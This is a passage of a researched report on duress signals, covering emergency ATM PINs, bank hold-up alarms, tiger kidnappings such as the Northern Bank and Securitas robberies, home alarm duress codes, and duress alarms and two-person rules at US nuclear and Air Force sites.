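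The best available crime rates came from banking associations' surveys of their members. The Illinois banking regulator reported that cash-machine crime had fallen during the 1990s from about one per million transactions to one per 3.5 million. Surveys in California found one per 1.2 million in 1992 and one per 2.5 million in 1995. These rates cover every kind of cash-machine crime, so they overstate robbery, but nobody knows how many crimes the banks failed to record. Even at these low rates, a billion transactions would bring between about 290 and 1,000 crimes, and according to Russikoff's patent, American cash machines handled billions of transactions a year.

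An emergency PIN could have helped in only some of these cases. Research from the 1990s, which the staff cited from a Justice Department guide, suggested that most robbers struck after the customer had taken out her money, when she had no further reason to type a PIN. Zingher's patent includes a variant in which every customer enters her PIN again just before the cash comes out. This would help if the robber arrives during the withdrawal, but not if he waits until the customer has the cash.

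Police response times also looked unpromising. According to the Justice Department, police reached only 26.4 percent of reported robberies within five minutes in 2006, and Zingher expected the alarm to go to a burglar-alarm company first, which could add delay. The staff noted, however, that a response within five minutes was not unusual. They thought the prospect of one might deter some robbers or persuade others to leave without hurting anybody, but they could not tell how often.

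### $25 a machine or $1,500

Zingher estimated that SafetyPIN would cost $25 a machine, or about $10 million for the roughly 400,000 cash machines in the United States. The estimate covered upgrading the computers that check PINs. It apparently left out licence fees, maintenance and additional staff, and it did not include equipment for police to receive the messages.

The Illinois regulator had estimated that physical changes would cost at least $1,500 a machine, or at least $7.5 million in total for the machines it regulated. That total excluded software and thousands of other machines in the state. At $1,500 each, changing all 400,000 machines in the country would cost $600 million, sixty times Zingher's figure.

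Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether engineers would have to alter each machine. Zingher, who had a product to sell, said they would not, and two companies with no stake in his patent largely agreed. Diebold thought individual machines probably needed no changes, and ACI Worldwide thought new software in the network would probably be enough. But Diebold also warned that reprogramming the central equipment that verifies PINs would be complex and would probably cost thousands of dollars per unit. ACI started a proper cost study while Illinois was considering a mandate, but abandoned it when the mandate failed. The $10 million and $7.5 million figures are therefore both rough guesses.

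Neither figure clearly includes the cost of making the system work between banks. When a Bank of America customer uses a Citibank machine, the two banks have to recognise her emergency PIN and get the police to the machine. Bank of America said the networks could not pass on such a message. Wells Fargo thought a reliable system would need the cooperation of thousands of organisations, since a customer might use any bank's machine. This may be a larger obstacle than the price of the software. A single bank that adopted the system would protect its customers only at its own machines, and they would have to remember which machines those were while someone was threatening them.

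### The Oakland buttons

The field evidence in the Commission's report concerns alarm buttons rather than PINs. Oakland's police were worried about crime near cash machines and asked Wells Fargo to fit buttons marked "911" to several of them. The police ended the trial after 500 alarms, all of them false, in less than six months, or nearly three a day.

Wells Fargo did not explain what had caused the alarms. The staff suggested accidents, pranks and nervous customers who mistakenly thought they were in danger. Some customers may also have wanted help with a transaction. That was why most people pressed the button that the borough of Sharon Hill, Pennsylvania, required on its only outdoor cash machine.

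The false alarms in Oakland are good evidence against putting an unguarded button on a public street, but much weaker evidence against an emergency PIN. Any passer-by can press a button, while a false alarm from a PIN requires a bank card and one particular wrong number. SafeAlert Systems, which supplied the Oakland buttons, later made them work only after a customer had inserted a card. The company said this greatly reduced false alarms, but Wells Fargo did not want to try again.

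The lack of genuine alarms is also weak evidence of whether victims would use a button. If ten machines each handled 5,000 transactions a month (an invented figure), they would process 300,000 in six months, and at the crime rates above there would probably be no robbery to report.

Supporters of the buttons had equally weak evidence. Police in Strongsville, Ohio, wrote that the city had two robberies at cash machines before it required buttons and none afterwards. Two robberies are too few to show a trend, and the city began requiring cameras and minimum lighting at the same time. SafeAlert advised customers not to press the button until the robber had gone, and when used that way the button is a quick way to report a crime rather than a duress signal.

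### The banks and the inventor

The banks' main objection was that an emergency PIN could get a customer hurt. Bank of America pointed out that its PINs could have up to twelve digits, and that a customer who struggled to enter hers backwards might make the robber suspicious. Wells Fargo feared that customers would stall, hoping the police were on their way. Diebold had discussed the idea with many banks and found none interested, for the same reason.

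This objection is plausible, but the study did not test it. The staff reported finding no evidence confirming the danger, and no evidence or analysis disputing it. They also knew of no careful study of how victims or robbers would behave. A researcher could easily test part of the question by asking volunteers to type their PINs backwards under time pressure and counting the errors.

The banks' better argument was that the losses were small. The Illinois regulator noted that machines generally limited withdrawals to about $200, and Wells Fargo said that its customers were not liable for unauthorised withdrawals. A Wells Fargo customer who signalled during an ordinary robbery would therefore be taking a risk mainly to save the bank's money. Wells Fargo advised customers to do as the robber said and let the cameras identify him, although a hood or mask would prevent this.

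Zingher was concerned with a different crime, express kidnapping, in which a criminal abducts someone and forces her to withdraw money, often at one machine after another. The victim could lose her life as well as $200, because some kidnappers kill their victims afterwards. The crime also lasts longer, which gives the police more time to respond, and each withdrawal gives them a new location. SafetyPIN would send them the victim's name and could draw on her driving-licence record, so that officers would not mistake her for the kidnapper.

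The staff accepted that one of their doubts might not apply to kidnappings. Robbers at a cash machine could respond to emergency PINs by waiting until the customer had her money, but a kidnapper needs the victim or her PIN before the withdrawal. The staff still questioned whether a kidnapped customer would be able or willing to use the code, and added that a criminal who knew the scheme could partly defeat it by making her list both PINs and choosing one at random. The banks' argument from small losses nevertheless fails for kidnappings, and nobody knew how many such kidnappings there were. ATM Marketplace reported that Zingher believed the lack of data on cash-machine robbery was intentional.

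Finally, Zingher replied that cash machines already had an emergency code for the employees who load them with money. The alarm company received that signal, he said, so it could also receive one from customers. The staff could not establish how many machines had such a code. If he was right, the existing codes would make his low estimate of the cost more believable, but they would not resolve the worry that customers would fumble, because a bank can train those employees but not its customers.

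The staff concluded that emergency PINs might not deter crime, might put some customers in more danger and could be expensive. They said the evidence did not definitively show whether the technology worked. ATM Marketplace's 2015 article on the New York bill nevertheless described the report as having "shot down" the idea.

### Since 2010

Zingher's patent has expired, so banks could now use his method without paying him a royalty, but this does not seem to have led any to adopt it. Police Magazine's *Could a 911 PIN Technology Prevent ATM Robberies?* (2018) reported that he had got nowhere with the banks and that they had ignored the Illinois law. The Commission's finding covers only the United States up to 2010, so it cannot rule out a later installation or one abroad, but there is no clear record of an emergency PIN on any cash machine up to 2026.

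In March 2025, Discovery Bank in South Africa brought the idea to phones by launching a panic code for its banking app (McLeod, 2025, *Discovery Bank launches panic code to combat banking app kidnappings*). If a kidnapper forces a customer to open the app, she enters the panic code instead of her usual one. According to Techpoint Africa, the app then appears to work normally while it alerts the bank's fraud team and law enforcement.

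Nigerians called for something similar later that year. A man named Udogwu wrote on X that robbers had taken his iPhone and withdrawn 2.6 million naira from his account, and a reply proposing a duress PIN gained wide support. WeeTracker's *An Unusual Effort By Banks To Save Nigerians In Duress Faces Complications* (2025) noted that both armed robbers and corrupt police officers force people to unlock their banking apps. An alarm that goes straight to the local police could make matters worse for the officers' victims.

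A banking app avoids the problem that Wells Fargo raised in 2009. The same bank runs the app and holds the account, so it can introduce a panic code without waiting for thousands of other organisations to agree. The code would also be available to the kind of victim Zingher was most concerned about, whose kidnapper may now be able to empty her account without driving her to a cash machine.

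## Silent alarms in banks, and staff whose families are held

Bank tellers often send silent hold-up alarms, which are probably the duress signal that people have used most in real emergencies. They are also one of the few such signals with national statistics. The FBI counted 7,048 bank crimes in 2004 in which the alarm system activated. By comparison, no bank customer is known to have sent an emergency PIN from an American cash machine.

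### The button, the foot rail and the bait money

A teller's hold-up button usually sits under the counter, where she can reach it without looking down. Some models have two buttons that she must squeeze together, so that she doesn't set off the alarm by bumping it with her knee. To use a foot rail, she slides a toe under a bar near the floor and lifts, which leaves both her hands in view. Both devices silently alert a monitoring centre.

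Bait money is a small bundle of banknotes whose serial numbers the bank has recorded. In some tills the bundle sits in a clip and keeps two electrical contacts apart. When the teller pulls the notes out, the contacts touch and send the alarm. The clip is the closest of the three devices to a duress code, because the teller sends the alarm while appearing to obey the robber's order to empty the drawer. She can also choose not to send it by leaving the bundle where it is.

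Under the Bank Protection Act of 1968, US federal regulators require each bank to appoint a security officer, write a security programme and train its staff. The bank must also have secure storage for cash, tamper-resistant locks, and an alarm or other suitable device for promptly notifying the police of a robbery or burglary. The rules let each bank decide where to put the alarm buttons and when a teller should press one.

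Much of the training, like the advice from BankersOnline and South Australia Police, tells bank staff to wait until the danger has passed before pressing the alarm button, by which time it only reports a crime.

### How often the alarm activates

Alarms activated in 89.5 percent of bank crimes in 2011, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Bank robberies by the numbers*, a trade-press article based on FBI data. The share was lower in 2019 to 2023, at 73 percent of robberies, according to a summary of FBI data by Pinkerton, a security company. Bank crime has also become rarer. Security Management's *FBI Data Illustrates Criminal Commonalities in Bank Robberies* reports 1,740 robberies, burglaries and larcenies for 2022. If alarms activated in 73 percent of those, that would be about 1,270 alarms in the year.

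Incomplete forms may explain some of the fall from 89.5 to 73 percent. They would also lower the recorded share of crimes in which cameras activated, which fell from over 97 percent to almost 90 even though banks had no obvious reason to switch their cameras off.

Broken equipment explains very little, because in 2004 the alarm functioned in 6,967 of the 7,048 crimes in which it was activated, or 98.9 percent. The bait-money clip cannot have triggered most of the alarms either. Robbers took bait money in 3,262 crimes that year, so at least 3,786 alarms came from something else, even if every bundle was wired to the alarm. From 2019 to 2023, robbers took bait money in only 12 percent of robberies.

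The statistics do not show when alarms were set off, so a teller who lifted the foot rail with a gun pointing at her is counted the same way as one who pressed a button as the robber left. They also combine every kind of alarm, although notes and spoken demands were so common in 2004 that most of the crimes must have been face-to-face robberies. Reporting to the FBI is incomplete. The Bureau also counts alarms per crime, which leaves out buttons pressed by accident, so the share of bank hold-up alarms that are false cannot be calculated from its figures.

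Even 73 percent is a high rate of use, probably because pressing the alarm carries so little risk for the teller. Adam Hoogland, who heads the FBI's violent crime unit, told Security Management that most bank robbers want to get in and out quickly. Once the robber has gone, the alarm puts nobody at the counter in danger. Only 0.35 percent of the robberies in Pinkerton's summary involved hostages.

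### One digit higher

Duress codes on home and office keypads have a much worse record. For years, many panels came with the "one plus" code, which is the user's normal code with the last digit raised by one. Users could easily type it by accident, because on a standard keypad six of the ten digits have the next number just to their right.

When an ordinary alarm is set off by mistake, the user hears the siren and can phone to cancel. A silent duress alarm makes no sound, so the user may not know to cancel it. Hamilton Police, in Ontario, say many users learn they have sent one only when a hefty fine arrives.

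False duress alarms also take up police time, because police give duress alarms some of their highest priority. In places with "verified response", officers attend a burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed that it is genuine. Hamilton exempts duress alarms from this rule. A confirming phone call could give the victim away, but police there warn that the exemption may have to change if false alarms continue.

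The alarm industry responded to false alarms with a standard for control panels, ANSI/SIA CP-01, which deals mainly with ordinary user mistakes. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *FARA Positions* (2019) lists forgetting the code, coming in through the wrong door and failing to disarm the system in time. Compliant panels leave the factory with the settings that should produce the fewest false alarms. The International Association of Chiefs of Police has urged towns and counties to require the standard for all panels.

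CP-01 also removed the "one plus" code, according to Security Systems News. Users can still have a duress code, but it must be a separate number. This makes it harder to enter by accident but easier to forget, and the industry accepted this trade-off. The standard doesn't change panels that are already installed, so the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, a trade body, asks dealers not to use the feature on panels outside the standard, according to Security Sales & Integration's *SIAC*. The False Alarm Reduction Association's model ordinance requires technicians to remove such codes, but only in towns that adopt it.

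Almost all keypad duress alarms from homes are apparently false. The coalition told Security Systems News that most owners of alarm companies with 30 or 40 years in business could not recall one residential duress signal that turned out to be real. It put the chance of a genuine one at "one in a million".

The recollection is believable, but the number is a figure of speech. If a company has received *n* duress signals and none was genuine, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true share of genuine signals is below about 3/*n*. An owner who had seen 500 false alarms and no real ones could rule out a share above about one in 170. To support one in a million, the industry would need about three million duress signals, all checked and none genuine. The claim also covers only homes, where robbers seldom need anyone to disarm an alarm. They are more likely to need that from a jeweller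 opening up in the morning.

### Hostages at home

In some robberies, a gang takes an employee's family hostage and sends him to fetch the money. People in Ireland and Britain call this a tiger kidnapping, because the gang stalks its victims first. The employee may spend hours within reach of a working alarm that he knows how to use, with no robber in the building.

The Irish Times' *Families of bank staff are increasing target for raiders* traces the crime to earlier improvements in security. After a wave of armed hold-ups in the 1980s, Irish banks made their branches harder to rob, and gangs began attacking the vans that restocked cash machines. The gangs turned to the families of bank staff after the van companies fitted boxes that stain the notes with dye when forced open.

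### Belfast, December 2004

On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, a man posing as a police officer told Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager at the Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast, that his sister had died in a car crash. An armed gang followed the man into the house. They covered his wife Karen's eyes and took her away. McMullan later testified that the gang told him through the night that they would shoot her if anything went wrong (The Irish Times, *Bank man tells of gang's death threats*).

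Other members of the gang went to the west Belfast home of Chris Ward, McMullan's 23-year-old colleague. They held his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend there and drove Ward to McMullan's house. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife* explains that the two men would have both sets of vault keys, one managerial and one supervisory, on Monday's late shift.

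They went to work around midday, carrying phones that the gang had given them. For about eight hours they had colleagues, guards and telephones around them, and the gang never entered the cash centre. At six o'clock Ward carried about £1 million out of the bank in a bag, as a trial run, and gave it to a man in the street. A white van then collected the rest in two loads, at about seven and eight, bringing the gang's total to £26.5 million.

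Ward knew that the bank had a confidential helpline for staff in his position to raise the alarm. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, he said he didn't call it because if you rang it, "your family were gone".

The panic button might not have helped either. Ward's barrister claimed in court that it was not connected, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. McMullan said he knew nothing about that, and the trial ended without a finding on it. A disconnected button would be a serious failure, but it would not explain the silence, because Ward's reason for not phoning applied to any alarm.

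Two passers-by came closer to stopping the robbery than any alarm did. At 8.10 pm they told traffic wardens about a suspicious van beside the bank. The police received the message at 8.13, and two officers reached the street on foot at 8.18, according to The Irish Times' *IRA denies it carried out #22m Belfast bank raid*. The van had gone by then, and the officers saw nothing wrong and took no further action.

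As ordered, McMullan and Ward then drove to Ward's home, where gang members were waiting. The gang eventually told them that Karen McMullan was safe and left. She had to find her own way out of a forest in County Down and needed treatment for hypothermia. RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery* reports that the alarm reached the police near midnight, almost four hours after the second van load.

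If Ward had signalled at noon, the police could have found his family, because the gang was holding them at his home. But nobody outside the gang knew where Karen McMullan was, and the gang might have killed her if the police had raided Ward's house. Each man therefore had to consider the other's family as well as his own.

### Tonbridge, February 2006

The gang that robbed the Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, also began by posing as police. On 21 February 2006 two men in uniform stopped the manager, Colin Dixon, on his drive home. He had been trained to stay in his car, hand over a note describing his job and follow the officers to a police station, but he got out when they told him to. The same men then told his wife that he had been in an accident, and drove her and their young child away.

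Dixon told the Old Bailey that he answered the gang's questions about the depot accurately because he was scared, KentOnline reported. False answers would also have been risky, because the gang could have checked much of what he said. It had an accomplice on the staff who had filmed inside the building with a camera hidden in his belt.

Dixon's best chance to signal came at about 1.20 am, when he rang the depot's bell with a gang member dressed as a police officer beside him. The control-room operator could see them through a window and was still behind a locked door. An agreed word or gesture might have kept that door shut. If Securitas had such a signal, Dixon did not use it. His wife and child were in the back of the gang's lorry. The operator, who was inexperienced, let the two men in.

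Once inside, the gang tied up 14 workers, and Dixon urged them to comply. Nobody pressed an alarm. One worker resisted by pretending to be clumsy. When told to drive a power lifter, he kept crashing it and finally wedged it against the lorry. In a raid lasting an hour and six minutes, the gang took £52,996,760 and left almost £154 million that would not fit in the lorry, according to KentOnline's *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'*.

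The gang locked the staff and the Dixon family in cash cages and left at about quarter to three. The prisoners waited half an hour, until they were sure that the men had gone, and then set off an alarm. The Independent's *Armed gang steals up to £40m after depot chief is abducted* confirms that this alarm alerted the police. Barclays had built the depot there in 1980 because three police stations were nearby, but neither the stations nor the alarm helped while the gang was inside with the hostages.

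### Dublin, February 2009

Shane Travers, a 24-year-old junior employee of the Bank of Ireland, did tell someone that a gang had taken hostages. On the evening of 26 February 2009, armed men burst into the house in County Kildare where he was staying. The next morning they drove his girlfriend, her mother and a five-year-old boy away, and sent him to the bank's cash centre at College Green in Dublin. They gave him a phone and a photograph of the hostages to show his colleagues.

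This gang did not need secrecy inside the bank because it expected the staff to see the photograph and help, and they did. At least two other men were there, and Travers is believed to have explained his situation to them. He filled four laundry bags with about €7.6 million and drove off at 7.15 am.

The banks had agreed with the gardaí, the Irish police, that in a kidnapping the bank would alert them before any money left the building. The Irish Times reported that the person appointed to make that call did so more than ten minutes after Travers drove away. By then he would have been almost at Clontarf station, less than two miles away, where he handed over the cash. The Independent reported instead that Travers alerted the gardaí ten minutes after the handover. In both accounts, the gardaí learned of the kidnapping only after the money had left the bank.

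The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, blamed the bank within hours. He said an earlier call would have let the gardaí put an operation in place. Doyle reported in *Banks pledge review of security* that the banks promised a complete review of their procedures.

It is much less clear who inside the bank was at fault. The bank sacked a security guard, David Lynch, for failing to follow its procedures during the kidnapping. When he challenged this at an employment tribunal, the bank conceded that it had dismissed him unfairly. It offered no evidence because it did not want sensitive information made public, according to The Irish Times' *Bank admits unfair dismissal*. Neither the dismissal nor the concession therefore shows whether Lynch followed the procedures. It is well established that the call was late, but the reason has never been examined at a public hearing. Travers's colleagues may have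 forgotten the rule, or they may have decided not to apply it after seeing the photograph.

It is also uncertain how much an earlier call would have achieved. Travers did not know where he was taking the money until the gang phoned him on the road, so his colleagues could not have told the gardaí where to wait. Officers could have tried to follow his car, but the gang might have seen them. The hostages were tied up in a vehicle in another county and did not free themselves until about 8.30, more than an hour after he left the bank.

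### Why a working alarm goes unused

The employee mainly cares whether a signal will make his family safer or put them in more danger. The money hardly affects his decision, because it belongs to the bank.

Suppose the gang is 2 percent likely to harm the hostages if the employee obeys, and 50 percent likely if it discovers that he has called for help. (Both numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the hostages are perfectly safe if the signal goes undiscovered, which is a generous assumption when the police don't know where they are. If the gang has a 10 percent chance of discovering the signal, the risk to the hostages is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, more than double the risk of obeying. Signaling lowers the risk only if the gang would miss the signal more than 96 times in 100. An employee who has spent the night with the gang and is carrying their phone has little reason to be that confident.

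The case for raising the alarm is stronger when responders can reach the hostages. In 1992 a man strapped what looked like explosives to a Los Angeles bank manager, Alan Butts, and his wife, and sent Butts to his branch for a briefcase of cash. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Hostages Safe After Foiled Bank Extortion* (1992) reports that Butts called the police when he got there. The explosives were fake, the man fled and the family was unharmed. Butts took a frightening risk, but he could tell the police that his family was being held in his own house.

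The Irish procedure also worked at least once. In November 2009, eight months after the Dublin robbery, a gang held a bank official and his family in Kilkenny. An Garda Síochána (2009) announced that a response team had managed the incident under the agreed protocols, that nobody had been physically injured and that no money had been handed over. The announcement leaves out who raised the alarm and how.

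These two cases show why it is risky to generalize from the three big robberies, which are famous because the gangs got away with so much money. Foiled attempts get a short news item. Charlie Flanagan, an Irish member of parliament, said in 2009 that tiger kidnappings were happening almost once a week. If he was even roughly right, most of them have left little public record, and nobody can say how often employees signalled or what happened when they did.

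Employees who stay silent can also come under suspicion. Prosecutors charged Ward with the Belfast robbery as the gang's inside man, and he was acquitted in 2008 when they abandoned the case. Irish police arrested Travers, questioned him for 48 hours and never charged him. He later sued the bank, alleging that it had tried to make him a scapegoat, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank official sues over tiger kidnap*. iMediaEthics' *Irish Newspaper Pays Bank of Ireland Employee* reports that the Sunday World paid him compensation and accepted in court that he was "a wholly innocent victim".

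A signal that triggered no reaction until the hostages were free might have spared both men some of this. It would not have saved the money, but it would have left a record from the time of the robbery that the sender was acting under threat. That record would be weak evidence on its own, because a real accomplice could send the same signal to look like a victim. The sender would also have to trust the receiver not to act for hours while the robbers took millions of pounds.

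### Locks that the employee cannot open

Banks can avoid relying on the employee's choice by making it impossible for him to hand over the money alone. A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right key or combination. A delay lock starts a countdown when someone enters the code and opens only when it ends, and ten minutes is a long wait for a robber who wants to leave quickly.

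A gang with hostages can wait overnight, and time locks would probably have stopped none of the three robberies. McMullan and Ward worked a normal shift. At College Green, the staff had already opened the vaults to prepare the morning's deliveries when Travers arrived at his usual time. The Tonbridge depot ran around the clock. A time lock can rule out a night raid, but a gang willing to wait for morning then holds the family for longer.

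Split keys, a form of the two-person rule, require two people to open the vault. RANE (2006), a risk-analysis firm, recommended them as a defence against tiger kidnapping, but the Northern Bank already had them when the gang took both keyholders. The keyholders may not have been hard to identify. Ward's barrister said the rota was pinned to the inside of a door, where 35 or 40 staff could read it, as well as cleaners and delivery workers. Split keys still force a gang to seize two households instead of one. They would work better if nobody knew the second keyholder's name until the shift began.

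A bank can also give control of the exit to someone whose family is safe. Magill's *Huge increase in robberies* notes that Ward walked past security guards with his £1 million, and that the gang's van parked outside the bank twice within an hour. The Northern Bank admitted that its security was inadequate. A rule that cash leaves only in a scheduled vehicle, after a guard has checked it, would not have depended on the staff whose families were held.

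The Dublin robbery shows the weakness of relying on colleagues to enforce such a rule, since they would have had to refuse a man holding a photograph of his captive girlfriend. It might be easier to leave the refusal to a stranger at head office, and easier still to leave it to a machine. In the Irish Examiner's *Bank staff appeal for high-level security talks*, the Irish bank workers' union asked for discussions on control by headquarters, who has access to cash and how much cash each bank holds. Holding less cash would make the crime less worthwhile, whatever locks the bank used.

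All these measures protect a family only if the gang knows about them before it picks a target. If the gang finds out afterwards, its plan has failed, but it still holds hostages and faces an employee who insists he cannot open the vault. Banks therefore have good reason to advertise their time locks and cash limits but keep their duress codes and keyholders' names secret.

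## Duress alarms and duress words at nuclear sites

Federal rules for US sites that hold material for nuclear weapons set out which guards must have a duress alarm, where it must sound and how often it must be tested, whereas American banks decide for themselves where to put their alarm buttons. The nuclear rules also forbid anyone to work alone with the material, so its safety doesn't depend entirely on a frightened employee raising the alarm.

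### Two alarm stations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States. One of its strictest rules, *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* (section 73.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations), dates from 1979 and covers companies that hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium in quantities that could be useful for making a bomb. These companies must provide duress alarms at every staffed entrance to the fenced "protected area", at guard stations inside it, and for every patrol.

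Each alarm must sound in two separate onsite stations, both staffed around the clock, so that no single act can stop the site from calling for help. The central station is inside the protected area, and its interior must not be visible from the perimeter. Both stations have bullet-resistant walls and their own duress alarms, since an intruder trying to silence the system would probably target the operators first. The company may not put one guard in charge of both halves of a duplicated system if that guard could then disable it.

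The alarms and their wiring must check themselves and report any fault or tampering. When an alarm goes off, operators in both stations see its type and location. Guards must also test the duress alarms at the start of every shift. With three shifts a day, each alarm is tested about 1,100 times a year, and a fault that the self-check missed would go unnoticed for no more than about eight hours.

These tests show that the button works, but not that a guard would press it at gunpoint. Exercises come closer to testing that. Each shift must hold one at least every four months, and a third must be mock attacks, but the rule does not require any exercise to include a guard acting under duress.

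Help is much closer than it is for a bank. The site must have a tactical response team of at least five people, backed by other armed guards. Unlike bank tellers, the team and guards must use enough force to prevent or impede a theft, including deadly force if they reasonably believe they need it to defend themselves or others.

### Power reactors

Section 73.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, is the equivalent rule for power stations, but it never mentions duress alarms. It is mainly about sabotage. Theft is a smaller worry because ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough to make a bomb.

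The rule requires at least ten armed responders to be available, and the person who controls the last entrance to the protected area must work inside a bullet-resistant structure. All security staff on duty must also be able to contact both alarm stations at any time, but an ordinary radio is little use to a guard if an intruder is listening beside him.

Power stations may have duress alarms anyway. Each station's operator writes a security plan, which the Commission approves and the operator must keep confidential, so the public rule shows only the minimum requirements.

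### The Energy Department's sites

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing and building American nuclear weapons, sets its own rules. Its *Physical Protection Program* (2021) requires a duress device at every fixed guard post, which can be a duress button on a mobile radio. At sites with the most important assets, portable radios must also have a duress button.

This order is more explicit than section 73.46 about what a coercer might notice. At the most sensitive sites, guards must be able to set off the alarm as unobtrusively as practicable. The alarm must sound in both alarm stations but not at the post where it was set off. If an operator in one alarm station sends a duress alarm, it sounds in the other.

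The Department requires only weekly tests of these systems, so a fault that nothing else revealed could last days longer than under section 73.46.

Operators must also distinguish duress alarms from the false alarms that sensors produce. At the most sensitive sites, the order allows each outdoor sensor one false alarm every 24 hours and each indoor sensor one every 2,400 hours. A site with 100 of each could have 101 false alarms a day and still comply. Alarms set off by wind or lightning would be extra, because the limits cover only alarms with no known cause. Duress alarms are easier to distinguish because a person has to send them and the system shows operators each alarm's type.

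### Duress words on Air Force bases

A duress word works over any telephone or radio, even one without an alarm button. The US Air Force's *Security Forces Standards and Procedures* (2014) provides for commanders to devise local duress codes for emergencies in which they do not want to alert an unauthorized listener. The instruction covers Air Force security forces generally, not only those that guard nuclear weapons.

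Luke Air Force Base's *Munitions Storage Area Security* (2001) makes the Arizona base's security squadron responsible for writing duress words. The instruction covers an ordinary munitions store and does not mention nuclear weapons. A separate manual explains how staff in the alarmed buildings should signal duress to the security forces, so both the people who open the buildings and those who answer their calls need to know the procedure.

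Suppose the duress word is "Thursday". A worker with an intruder beside her could phone to say she needs the building open until Thursday. The person who answers has to recognise the word and carry on talking as if nothing had happened.

When the munitions controller receives a duress signal, he must notify the security forces and begin an emergency checklist. He must also tell the gate guard to secure every gate and stand by to let the response team in. This should keep the munitions on the base, but an intruder may notice the gates closing while he still has the worker with him. If the gate guard sent the signal, he could not safely carry out the controller's order.

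The gate guard also has a duress button. Munitions control keeps the key that resets it, so an intruder at the gate cannot force the guard to cancel the alarm. Luke required duress alarm tests every three months, far less often than the nuclear rules do.

Neither the Air Force's paragraph on duress codes nor the Luke instruction specifies how many duress words a base should have, how often it should change them or what it should do if an outsider learns one. Commanders presumably settle these points in local documents. Some current rules are also closed to the public. For example, the Air Force limits one supplement to a security manual to holders of a Defense Department identity card and members of certain allied forces.

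Changing a duress word regularly reduces the chance that the current one has leaked. Suppose 200 people know the word, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting it slip in any given month (both figures are invented). The chance that it leaks within a year is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or 91 percent. If the base changes the word every month, each word has an 18 percent chance of leaking before it is replaced. But 200 people then have to learn a new word twelve times a year, and under stress some may use an old one.

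A leaked duress word can be worse than none, because the victim thinks she is signalling in secret when the intruder knows what she has said. A base that had already taught its staff an alternate word could switch as soon as it suspected a leak. A separate word for exercises would let staff practise without bringing an armed response or repeating the real word over the radio.

### The two-person rule

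The two-person rule forbids anyone from carrying out a sensitive act alone. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone enters an area where a company stores or processes bomb material. The US armed forces apply a similar rule to nuclear weapons, and some computer systems have a version called multi-party authorization.

Unlike a duress alarm, the two-person rule protects the material even if the victim forgets the code or is too afraid to use it. A coercer who controls only her must also coerce or deceive her colleague.

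At least two people who are not authorized to enter the area must also search every package and vehicle that leaves it, so a coercer who wanted to take plutonium out in a package would have to control or fool at least four people.

The same principle applies to the alarms. At a power reactor, an operator in one alarm station cannot switch off a detector or unlock a protected entrance unless the operator in the other station agrees. Luke divided the work at its gate in a similar way during periods of high threat. One person met visitors outside and checked their badges while an armed guard operated the gate from indoors, so an intruder who seized the person outside would still have been outside the gate.

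At its most sensitive sites, the Department of Energy requires two people whenever someone has access to the inner parts of an alarm system, but only one of them has to be trained on the equipment. The other can be a guard, who is much less useful if he doesn't know what tampering looks like. The department requires the second person to know enough about the work to detect malicious tampering only if the technician has no security clearance. That makes sense if the worry is that the technician might be a spy, since clearance is some evidence that she isn't. It is less reassuring if someone has kidnapped her children to coerce her, because she could have passed every check the week before.

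### How the rule and the alarm work together

Under the two-person rule, the second worker can raise the alarm as well as refuse to help an intruder. If an intruder holds one worker at gunpoint, the other may be able to reach a button or say the duress word. The rule can only delay an intruder who is prepared to use force on both workers, so someone still has to use the alarm to call the response team.

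A duress signal could also trigger the two-person rule. The Code of Federal Regulations requires workers in the most important parts of a power reactor to stay within sight of each other only when there is a credible threat to the site or other credible information. Without a signal, a worker whose family had been kidnapped overnight could go in alone the next morning because nobody at the plant would know. If she warned a colleague, the plant could start pairing people up without revealing who gave the warning.

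Reactors that use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, have a permanent version of the rule. Whenever anyone has access to the equipment that moves the unused fuel, two people must be in the area around the spent fuel pool and in sight of each other. The security supervisor and the operations manager on shift must both approve removing the locks on that equipment, so a coercer would have to put pressure on two managers from different departments.

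### When the coercer controls both people

Both protections can fail at once if a gang takes the families of two workers hostage, as the Northern Bank robbers did. Both workers then have the same reason to comply and not to call for help.

Adding a second victim may not even make a signal more likely. Suppose a worker whose family is in danger has a 20 percent chance of signalling. With two such workers deciding independently, the chance that at least one signals is 36 percent. But each now has to consider the other's family too. If that halves each worker's chance to 10 percent, the chance of a signal falls to 19 percent, slightly below the figure for one worker alone. (The starting figure and the halving are both invented.)

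The site's armed team cannot rescue a family held elsewhere, and the worker knows the team has orders to stop the material from leaving, whatever the gang has threatened to do.

On the other hand, she has a stronger reason to signal than a bank employee does. A bank can replace stolen money, but stolen plutonium could kill thousands of people, perhaps including the family she is trying to protect. Some people in her position would raise the alarm for that reason, but it would be unwise to design a site's security assuming that everyone would.

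The searchers at the exit are harder for a gang to target. They do not work with the material, so a gang that has studied the people who do may know little about them.

### What anyone knows about real use

There is no well-known case of a duress word stopping an attempt to steal or misuse a nuclear weapon. This is very little evidence about whether the words work, because such attempts must be extremely rare. If nobody has ever forced a guard to help steal a weapon, even an effective duress word would have had no such theft to stop.

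The successful use of a duress signal could also stay secret, because governments have good reason not to reveal how close an intruder came to a weapon or which duress word exposed him. If the intruder fled before the guards arrived, even the people on the site might disagree about what had happened.

The sites themselves probably have better information on alarms. Power reactor operators must record every alarm from their detection systems, its cause, and how staff dealt with it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect those records. Department of Energy sites must also keep alarm records. These records could show how often guards press a duress button by accident.

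At its most sensitive sites, the Department requires staff to label each alarm from the intrusion system as intrusion, false, nuisance, authorized or maintenance. Duress has no label of its own, so an inspector who wanted to know how often guards had signalled under a real threat or by mistake might have to read the individual entries.

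## Security checks of wartime agents and signals by prisoners

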